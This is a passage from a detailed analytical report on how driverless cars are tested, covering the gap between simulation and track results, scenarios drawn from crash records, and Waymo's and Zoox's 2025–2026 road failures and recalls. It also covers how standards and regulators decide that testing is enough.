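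The team ran 1,294 simulations. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of runs. The team picked two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. They then repeated each case several times on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Same verdict on the track |
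|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 5 (100%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Simulation was useful for choosing track tests because it found a rare kind of failure that then occurred in more than half of the runs.

The safe verdicts look more reliable, with 14 of 15 correct, but with so few runs the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 32%. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes were wrong, simulation would have missed about 85 unsafe cases. If five eighths of the 26 simulated failures were real, it would have correctly identified only about 16. The number missed is probably lower than 85, because ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones.

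The track results also varied between runs of the same case, with the smallest distance in one case ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Fremont and colleagues suggest several causes, including errors in the car's starting position, a hand-operated trigger for the dummy, and different computers in the car and the laboratory. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. When the researchers fed the conditions from four track runs back into the simulator, the simulated paths differed from the real ones much more than from each other. Small samples are hard to avoid in track testing. Eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

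Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) obtained a larger sample in *Mind the Gap!* by using a 1:16 scale model car on an 11-metre track. Three neural networks steered the car, with no other traffic. They disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. They ran each combination of network, effect and strength for one lap in simulation and one on the real track.

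The cars left their lane at almost the same rate in simulation and on the real track, in 197 of 285 simulated laps (69%) and 206 of 285 real ones (72%). Individual results differed more than these totals suggest. Of 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation, they failed 25 on the real track. Since the totals differ by only nine, the networks must also have passed some real laps that they failed in simulation. The study's counts imply that the pass/fail results matched in roughly 85% of laps. When the comparison also included where the car left the track and whether it recovered, agreement was 58%. Where the severity differed, the real result was worse in 76 cases and the simulated one in 44.

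Attacks on the images, using patterns computed to mislead the networks, had the opposite effect. In 36 tests, the real result was milder than the simulated one 16 times and never worse. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real camera images weakens the attacks. The direction of the error depends on the kind of test, so a developer cannot correct for the gap by adding a fixed margin to every simulated result.

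Some of the disagreement may not come from the simulator. The team trained a separate version of each network for each world, so the software under test differed. They also drove only one lap per combination, which makes a consistent difference hard to tell from ordinary variation. Still, they were able to use the simulated passes to choose real tests. They measured how uncertain each network was about its steering during the passed laps, and selected the laps with above-median uncertainty. This cut the number of real tests from 86 to 42 and still caught 21 of the 25 failures.

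More recent physical tests remain small. The ScenGE team's 30 runs with a full-size test vehicle repeated only scenarios designed to be dangerous, so they could reveal false alarms but not missed failures. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) checked for both, though on a small robot rather than a car. Simulation predicted 67% of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail. Another 28 disturbances looked harmless in simulation but drove the robot out of bounds. The paper concludes that a simulated failure is a useful lead, but a simulated pass does not prove a disturbance safe.

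Developers who cannot afford track tests can at least compare results from different simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each scenario in three simulators and counts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three. This should remove many false alarms. However, if only one simulator models glare properly, the method discards real failures caused by glare. It also cannot detect failures that all three simulators miss.

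### Scenarios from crash records

A simulator can reproduce a real failure only if someone puts the right situation into it. Records of driverless vehicle crashes are an obvious source of such situations. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan start from 2,295 reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and use a language model to turn them into simulated scenarios.

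The two researchers first remove 384 reports with redacted descriptions. They then keep only crashes in which both road users were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the simulator can easily reproduce those movements. This leaves 235 reports, or about 10% of the original set. The test set therefore excludes real failures that the simulator cannot easily reproduce, such as a vehicle reversing into something.

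An algorithm sorts the 235 crashes into 20 groups, and the language model writes one scenario for each group. It rewrites the report, converts the text into simulator settings, then adjusts those settings to bring the two vehicles closer together. The rewritten report can differ from the real crash. If the other driver ran into the back of the driverless car, the model may replace it with a different but plausible crash, because the original would not test the driving software. In at least one case, the reports had no useful description, so the model made one up.

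Parashar and Fan tested a simple driver model, not the software of any vehicle in the reports. Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the road type, movements and roadworks of their crash group. The driver model crashed immediately in four scenarios, all with roadworks. In one of these, the language model had added the roadworks by mistake, as the crash group had none. That scenario exposed a real weakness in the driver model, which often hit traffic cones, but it did not replay a real failure.

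The records correct one bias by including situations that a test engineer might not have listed. They also introduce another, because they cover crashes that have already happened, mostly to earlier software, on roads where companies chose to drive. Nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, but it is impossible to tell whether that is few or many without knowing how often the vehicles passed roadworks.

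### Learned simulators

Learned simulators let testers stage some scenes that they otherwise could not. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates camera images and matching laser-scanner data for scenes that Waymo's cars may never have encountered. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it further to turn that visual knowledge into the output of Waymo's sensors. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

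Engineers can describe a scene, weather or time of day to Waymo's model in words, or arrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also change the ego vehicle's driving in a recorded event, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Methods that rebuild a scene purely from recordings produce visibly broken images when the vehicle strays too far from its original route. Waymo reports that its model keeps the scene realistic and consistent because it can generate what the cameras did not record.

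The simulator's ability to invent convincing scenes is both an advantage and a risk for testing. Testers can tell from a broken image that a simulator has run out of data, but they may not notice when it invents a convincing one. They cannot check an altered version of a recorded event against reality, because it never happened. Simulated laser data for an elephant are similarly hard to check if no Waymo car has scanned one. Waymo calls the simulations highly realistic in its announcement but gives no figures for how often the vehicle behaves the same way in them as on the road. The company could measure this for ordinary scenes by simulating events its cars have already driven through and comparing the results.

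People at Waymo still choose the scenes by writing the prompts and placing the road users. A low trailer behind an ordinary car is harder to think of than an elephant, and it will be tested only if an engineer asks for one or one happens to appear in a generated scene. Even then, the trained model generates how the trailer looks to the laser scanner, which determines whether the software detects it.

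Waymo's model can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations. These scenarios depend less on an engineer's imagination because they come from other people's drives, although somebody still has to select the videos. Dashcams don't record laser data, so the model has to infer the distances that an autonomous vehicle's scanner would have measured.

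## Failures of driverless cars on public roads in 2025 and 2026

In several of the failures that American regulators investigated in 2025 and 2026, driverless cars endangered people without hitting anything. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. A robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into thick smoke at a fire. The filings describe some of these failures in enough detail to consider whether a tester could have anticipated them and whether a search for crashes would have found them.

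### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

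Waymo explained the cause in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer submits for a recall. The driving software includes a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo, this feature caused no problems around school buses until a software release dated 20 August, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and moved it on to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

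Engineers could easily have identified this scenario type, because the traffic code includes the duty to stop and Waymo's software already had special rules for school buses. The fault arose when a change to one part of the software disrupted an older feature in another part, so the tests that the previous release had passed were no evidence about the new one.

The fault was also rare enough that a road trial could have missed it. The cars received twelve citations in about nine weeks while driving two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a one-million-mile trial of the new release would have had about an even chance of ending without a citation. The true rate of violations was higher, because many violations never lead to a citation.

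The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, its drivers had reported no problems with Waymo, and the district checked its video only after hearing about Atlanta. In a letter of 20 November, it listed 19 violations. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* gives the district's average as 1.5 a week and reports that five occurred after Waymo announced its software updates on 5 November. The cars in those five may still have been running the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said in December that the fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools.

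Later violations are harder to attribute to the rollout. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the count was 24, up five in eight weeks. That was slower than before, although the period included holidays.

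One of the January violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the opposite side of a five-lane road in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

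A simulation of the driving software alone would have recorded a correct stop here. The car's next move would have depended on the answer the testers gave it, so this failure could not have occurred if every simulated assistant had been right. A score based on minimum distance would also have missed it, because at least one lane lay between the car and the bus and the run would have looked like ordinary oncoming traffic. In Atlanta, the car came closer to people, and a distance score might have caught that run if the scenario included the children. It is more reliable to fail any run in which the car passes the bus while the stop arm is out.

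### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether a software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). It also promised to answer NHTSA's questions. The company supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre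 une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

The update did not end the violations, but the fact that most of them came after the fix does not mean that the problem got worse. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix's rollout, whereas almost a year, including roughly 35 weeks of school, passed between the rollout and the query. Even if the weekly number of violations had fallen by two thirds, those 35 weeks would have had as many violations as about 12 weeks at the old rate, which is more than in the nine weeks before the fix. Waymo's fleet also grew during that year.

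Waymo's reply is consistent with this, since it leaves four months between the fix and the last citation. A clean record since March would be an improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays. But a citation is issued only if somebody records the car and decides to fine its owner, so violations may still occur in a period without citations.

### Closed lanes and police directing traffic

Roadworks are at least as familiar as school buses. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026) reports more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in the first half of 2026 in which Waymo cars failed to recognise freeway construction zones or closed ramps. In some of them, the cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

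Waymo suspended freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. NHTSA described the defect as software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed". Waymo had not finished a remedy. It temporarily restricted freeway driving and promised an update that would make its cars avoid such zones and detect when they were already inside one.

Waymo's cars had the same trouble again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described three cars entering an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, on Highway 280, another Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing the traffic, and briefly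 drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo answered that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It will have to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country, having previously operated on freeways in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

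On 20 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo's immediate remedy for the first was again to keep the cars off freeways. This protects road workers by removing the scenario type from the ODD, but it doesn't improve the software's ability to handle it.

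A collision score could easily steer a search away from closed lanes. The closed part of a freeway is often the emptiest, so a car that drives into it has more space around it than one that stays in traffic. Minimum distance goes up, and time to collision may be undefined because there is nothing ahead. The score gets worse only if the scenario includes workers or machines and the car nears them. Testers can easily write a rule that fails any run in which the car enters a closed area, provided the simulated road marks which areas are closed.

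The overtaking attempt on Highway 280 involved a traffic break, a manoeuvre that many drivers have never heard of. One or more police cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic behind them, for example while a crew clears debris. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, had not known the term before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. An engineer listing scenarios in another state might leave out traffic breaks, but the California Highway Patrol would include them, so this scenario type could have been identified by consulting the police.

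The tester would also have to specify that the police car's movements mean other vehicles should stay behind it. If the simulator treats the police car as an ordinary vehicle that keeps changing lanes, a driverless car that overtakes it at a safe distance will pass the test.

Traffic direction by hand varies even more. Hogan asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the person giving signals, if that person is not a police officer, or if the signals send it onto a freeway where it is not allowed to drive. The answers depend on authority and intention, so they can differ between two scenes with identical positions and speeds. Koopman's example of the two stop signs, one fixed and one held by a construction worker, has the same difficulty.

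### The fire scene

On 20 June 2026, a Zoox car came to a street where heavy smoke hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A Zoox employee then guided it remotely, and it reversed out. According to the recall report released by NHTSA, which Barmann quotes, the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke", so the car may enter an area of low visibility. Zoox recalled all its autonomous vehicles in July.

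An engineer could have listed "fire scene" and probably "smoke" as scenario types, but would have been less likely to include a fire scene whose edge was marked only by smoke. A template in which firefighters have always put out cones would only test whether the car stops for cones. The smoke's density, its drift and the time it takes to cover the road would each need separate parameters.

A collision score would not have flagged the run as reported, because the car stopped. A check for hard braking might have flagged it, but only after the car was already inside. The result of a simulated version also depends on how the simulator models smoke for cameras and laser scanners. If it draws smoke as a grey haze that the laser passes through, the car may detect the fire engines behind it and stop in time, and the tester would record a pass for a scenario that the car fails on the road.

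The Zoox incident shows that a vehicle can encounter a combination of familiar things, such as a fire, smoke and an open street, that its software cannot interpret. One incident is too few to estimate how often Zoox cars would fail near fires.

### Naming a scenario type does not cover it

Waymo had named the closed-lane type by June at the latest. It had more than a dozen real examples, and a recall required it to find a remedy. At least eleven more incidents followed in October and November.

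A scenario type can be on a test checklist and still be mostly untested. Suppose an engineer lists "closed freeway lane". Cones, barrels, barriers, flares or parked vehicles can mark the closure, which can affect one lane, several lanes, a ramp or the whole carriageway, by day or by night. A lorry ahead may or may not hide where the closure begins, and workers may be near the start, further on or absent. These details make 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 240 combinations, but the engineer can tick the type off the list after a single run. If the software fails in three of the 240, a tester who runs 20 different combinations chosen at random has a 77% chance of missing all three.

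Real failures can also involve factors that a scenario template leaves out. A template for school buses might vary the manufacturer, the lights and the direction of approach, all of which NHTSA or the school district had reason to ask about. It would be unlikely to include a wrong answer from a remote assistant, which is part of the company's operations, or the software classifying the car as in the way of the bus, which is an internal state. NHTSA asked about both the role of remote assistance and the reasoning behind each violation in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also divided the scenario type by the stage of the stop: a bus preparing to load, loading, or finishing, and any pass while the arm is out.

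Waymo's November update changed the software so that it would not prioritize clearing the road over waiting for the bus, and made other improvements. The update could remove the failures caused by the August release, but it could have prevented the 12 January failure only if it also stopped the car from acting on a wrong answer. A developer who considers school bus failures repaired after fixing one fault may leave other causes in place, because this groups failures by what they look like, as the clustering methods in earlier sections do.

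### What the public record leaves out

These incidents don't show which school bus or roadworks scenarios Waymo had simulated. Waymo wrote in the recall report that it deployed the update after "successful validation", but did not describe the tests. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for more information, including every related test and simulation, the measures and criteria Waymo used, and the results.

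A failure on the road may have causes other than a gap in scenario coverage. Waymo may never have tested the August software in a simulation of a car waiting for a school bus. Or it may have run that simulation and seen the software pass, either because the simulated bus behaved differently from a real one or because the test ended before the car moved off. It may also have seen the software fail and judged the failure too rare to hold up the release. The first case calls for more scenarios, the second for better simulation or longer runs, and the third for a stricter decision rule.

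The count of incidents is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential in its summary of the query and listed eight citations from Austin, while the district had documented 19 violations. The district's count depended on its cameras, so a city without cameras might have had just as many violations without recording any.

The most important missing number is how often the cars met a stopped school bus and behaved correctly. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for each vehicle. Without it, 24 violations could mean a failure rate of one bus in ten or one in ten thousand.

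### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers quotes alongside the November recalls. In a statement to The Independent about the school buses, the company also claimed "12x fewer" crashes that injure pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%. In *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record*, Perez (2026) describes the record as improving, with caveats.

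Such a percentage is stronger evidence when it is based on more crashes. The two invented comparisons below both give a reduction of 95%. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent and the human crash rate were known exactly.

| Serious crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance | Serious crashes by the driverless cars | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
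| 20 | 1 | 72% to 99.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 88% to 98% |

Deaths are even rarer. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. At a constant two million miles a week, they would have reached about 220 million by the end of September 2026, and the true total is probably higher because the fleet has grown. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.4 deaths over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison regardless of how many deaths Waymo has had.

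A robotaxi that drives on city streets should also be compared with people driving on the same kinds of street, using the same definition of a serious crash for both. When Waymo withdraws its cars from freeways, the human benchmark should exclude freeway driving too.

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would barely reflect how often driverless cars illegally pass stopped school buses. If the second invented comparison covered 100 million miles, cars that committed one school bus violation per 1.5 million miles would illegally pass about 67 stopped buses. If one such pass in a thousand led to a serious crash, the violations would add 0.07 crashes to the existing five, and the reduction would fall from 95.0% to 94.9%. A company can truthfully report far fewer crashes than human drivers while its cars keep breaking a rule that protects children, because cars rarely encounter stopped school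 buses and most illegal passes cause no harm.

It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district adopted the current system. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped buses, but the recall report gives neither number.

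Unlike human drivers, all cars running the same software share its faults, so a citation for one car changes nothing until engineers update them all. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The August release gave thousands of cars the same fault within weeks, and on 9 November three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000, according to Claims Journal. At that size, if each car drove as far as in the autumn of 2025, a fault that causes one violation per 1.5 million miles would cause about ten a week.

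On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. This type of scenario is one of the first an engineer would write, and any collision score would flag it. Comparisons with human drivers count this incident as an injury crash but leave out the 24 illegal passes in Austin.

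## How developers and regulators decide that testing is enough

Developers release driverless cars without a complete list of the scenarios the cars will meet. They base the decision to release on test results, mileage and engineering judgement. Regulators increasingly ask for a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, along with limits and monitoring to contain any risks the tests missed.

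### When companies stop testing

*In the Driver's Seat*, a July 2026 study, reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. To decide when to end a stage of testing, one interviewee compared the results with requirements the team had set before the campaign. Two used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether they needed more tests. Two relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said that time and resources also affect how much a team tests.

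Two interviewees described waiting for data saturation before releasing a whole vehicle. This is the point at which the company has collected enough driving data and the vehicle keeps behaving as expected. One stressed that it is hard to say how much road data is enough. By the formula for failure-free miles, a company that drove ten million miles without a new kind of failure could be 95% confident that any particular new kind occurs less than once in 3.3 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week could still encounter such a failure every 12 days.

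The study identifies 13 challenges in four areas.

| Area | Challenges | Responses that interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases less varied than real traffic | Adding road data and generated scenarios |
| Fidelity | Gap between simulation and reality; perception hard to test; software that behaves differently once installed in the vehicle | More realistic simulators; new tests after installation |
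| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that nobody can reproduce; vehicle logs hard to retrieve; too little time and equipment | Remote access to logs; no general answer to unreproducible failures |
| Deciding on release | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for learned software; no comparable public benchmarks | Calls for common standards and benchmarks; no general answer to the first two |

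The interviewees knew how to make a scenario collection larger, but none reported an established way to tell when coverage or realism was sufficient.

The study acknowledges that its nine participants cannot represent the industry. The researchers found seven of them through existing contacts and did not inspect any company's tests. None was based in the United States, where the failures in the previous section occurred. Even if the sample had been random, finding no method at nine companies would be consistent with up to 28% of all companies having one.

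*Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes. One expert said, "At some point one has to say: we tested enough," and wanted a formal rule for when that point comes. Several others doubted that simulation could replace real-world tests for final approval.

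The two teams asked different questions and grouped the answers differently, so the drop from 31 challenges to 13 is not a sign of progress. Beringhoff and colleagues concentrated on the practical work of building and running tests. Eleven of their 13 experts said it was hard to create the situation they wanted to test. For example, a tester may set up a close cut-in, but the vehicle slows down early and avoids it. Both studies list stopping criteria, the choice of scenarios and the gap between simulation and reality as challenges. Only the 2026 list includes safety arguments for learned software.

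### The safety case

Several of the rules below rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to release. The developer splits the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

For the cut-in, the main claim might be that the vehicle avoids every collision a competent driver would avoid. The developer would have to support at least four smaller claims: the template's ranges match real traffic, the tests cover the template, the simulator's results agree with track tests, and the template leaves out no important factor. Recordings, coverage measurements and repeated track runs can support the first three. To support the fourth, the developer can only report that engineers looked for missing factors and found none. A factor they missed, such as the low trailer behind car A, would make the fourth claim false.

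Writing the claim down gives an independent assessor something to challenge, but it does not settle how much risk is acceptable. One person interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* used diagrams of this kind and still found it hard to decide what is "safe enough", since the answer may involve ethical and legal judgement.

### What the standards and regulations require

The main rules treat unknown scenarios in different ways.

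| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of unknown scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022; second edition in preparation | The developer shows statistically that their risk is low enough, and watches for new ones after release. |
| ISO 34502 | Published in 2022, for motorways and similar roads | The developer aims to prevent all foreseeable and preventable collisions; unforeseeable ones fall outside that aim. |
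| UL 4600 | First published in 2020; third edition in 2023 | The developer expects surprises, looks for them in operation and corrects the safety case. |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; amended in March 2026 | The manufacturer generates further foreseeable scenarios and shows that the vehicle can handle untested conditions. |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN vehicle forum approved both in June 2026; No. 185 not yet in force | The manufacturer presents a safety case and monitors its vehicles on the road. |

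ISO 34502 treats a crash as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. If another car cuts in 5 metres ahead and brakes hard, no human driver could react in time, so the developer need not prevent that crash. Whether a scenario is foreseeable depends more on whom the developer asks, as with California's traffic breaks.

UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. It also requires the developer to measure whether the claims in the safety case hold on the road. For example, a developer who claims that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 100,000 stopped school buses would have to count how many stopped buses the cars encounter and how many they illegally pass.

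The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It includes a minimum list of scenarios, some with exact limits. A vehicle with seated, belted passengers must avoid hitting a car that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

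$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

and the car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is braking of 6 m/s², $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds allowed for reaching full braking. If the other car is 60 km/h slower, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The formula gives no clear answer for the cut-in from the first section, where both cars have the same speed at that moment and the time to collision is undefined.

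Beyond this list, the manufacturer must create scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations and document how it created them. If the vehicle depends on remote staff, the scenarios must include mistakes by those staff, such as the wrong answer that led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin. For untested conditions within the ODD, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. The regulation mentions minimum coverage thresholds but doesn't set any, and it doesn't define terms such as "sufficient test coverage".

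The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The second condition would keep a good overall crash record from hiding poor performance around school buses, but only if someone had listed school buses as a scenario. Simulation alone is not enough for approval, so the authority must also conduct or witness physical tests, and the manufacturer must show how well its simulator agrees with physical results.

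The regulation suggests an overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate for human drivers. Demonstrating that target with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU's small-series scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. Even if a manufacturer put 1,500 cars on the road at the start of each year and drove them day and night, it would need about 20 months to collect those hours, so the authority has to decide long before the evidence exists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the registration limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which cars drive at no more than 30 km/h.

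The UN rules require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft global regulation has no single performance threshold. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records that Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests. This approach suits software that changes often and roads that differ between countries, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

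The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. They will have adopted it by the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Regulators are already working on gaps in the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in October that some requirements have no provision for assessing them. Japan raised the difficulty of explaining decisions by end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to planning.

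China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal law, and NHTSA can intervene afterwards. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance. The failures of 2025 and 2026 involved three of those four subjects.

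### Limiting the harm from untested scenarios

A developer can keep the vehicle away from conditions it handles badly by restricting its operational design domain (ODD). It can exclude snow, night driving or a difficult junction before release, or restrict the ODD later, as Waymo did when it suspended its freeway service in May 2026. This works only for problems that someone has already identified, and only if the vehicle recognises when it is about to leave its ODD. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to detect conditions such as rain, fog, darkness and missing lane markings. Excluding heavy smoke would not have helped the Zoox car, because its software failed to detect the smoke. Detection can also come too late. If a fog bank suddenly cuts the view to 60 metres, a car that needs 75 metres to stop cannot stop before reaching an obstacle that first appears at that distance.

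A vehicle that detects a problem it cannot handle can fall back to a safe stop. Under the EU regulation, it normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and tries to stop in the safest possible place. At that limit, stopping from 108 km/h takes 7.5 seconds and 112 metres. A failed sensor can trigger the stop, but a car that misclassifies an unfamiliar scene as familiar will keep driving. The stopped car can become a hazard in a motorway lane or in front of a fire engine. It also needs a sound decision about when to move again, which the remote assistant did not give the Waymo car in Austin.

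Staged release exposes fewer people to a new fault by giving the software to part of the fleet first. One interviewee in *In the Driver's Seat* described release phases with mileage targets. The target has to be high enough for the fault to appear. If a company had installed the faulty school bus software in 5% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week, those cars would have covered 400,000 miles in four weeks. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, they would have had a 77% chance of receiving none, and the company might then have extended the release to every car. The conditions must also match those of the next stage, since a trial during the summer holidays, for example, would include hardly any school buses.

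Field monitoring can reveal scenario types that no engineer listed, but someone has to decide which events count as warnings. EU rules require vehicles to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, safe stops and requests to remote staff. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus may trigger none of these. In Austin, the evidence that cars had done this came from cameras on the school buses. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay. If it identifies a new scenario and changes the vehicle to correct a significant safety problem, it has a month to report that.

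Regulators are also looking for signs of danger that appear before a crash. The European Commission presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to a UN working group in October, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such measures could detect a car that follows too closely, but they would not detect an illegal pass made at a safe distance.

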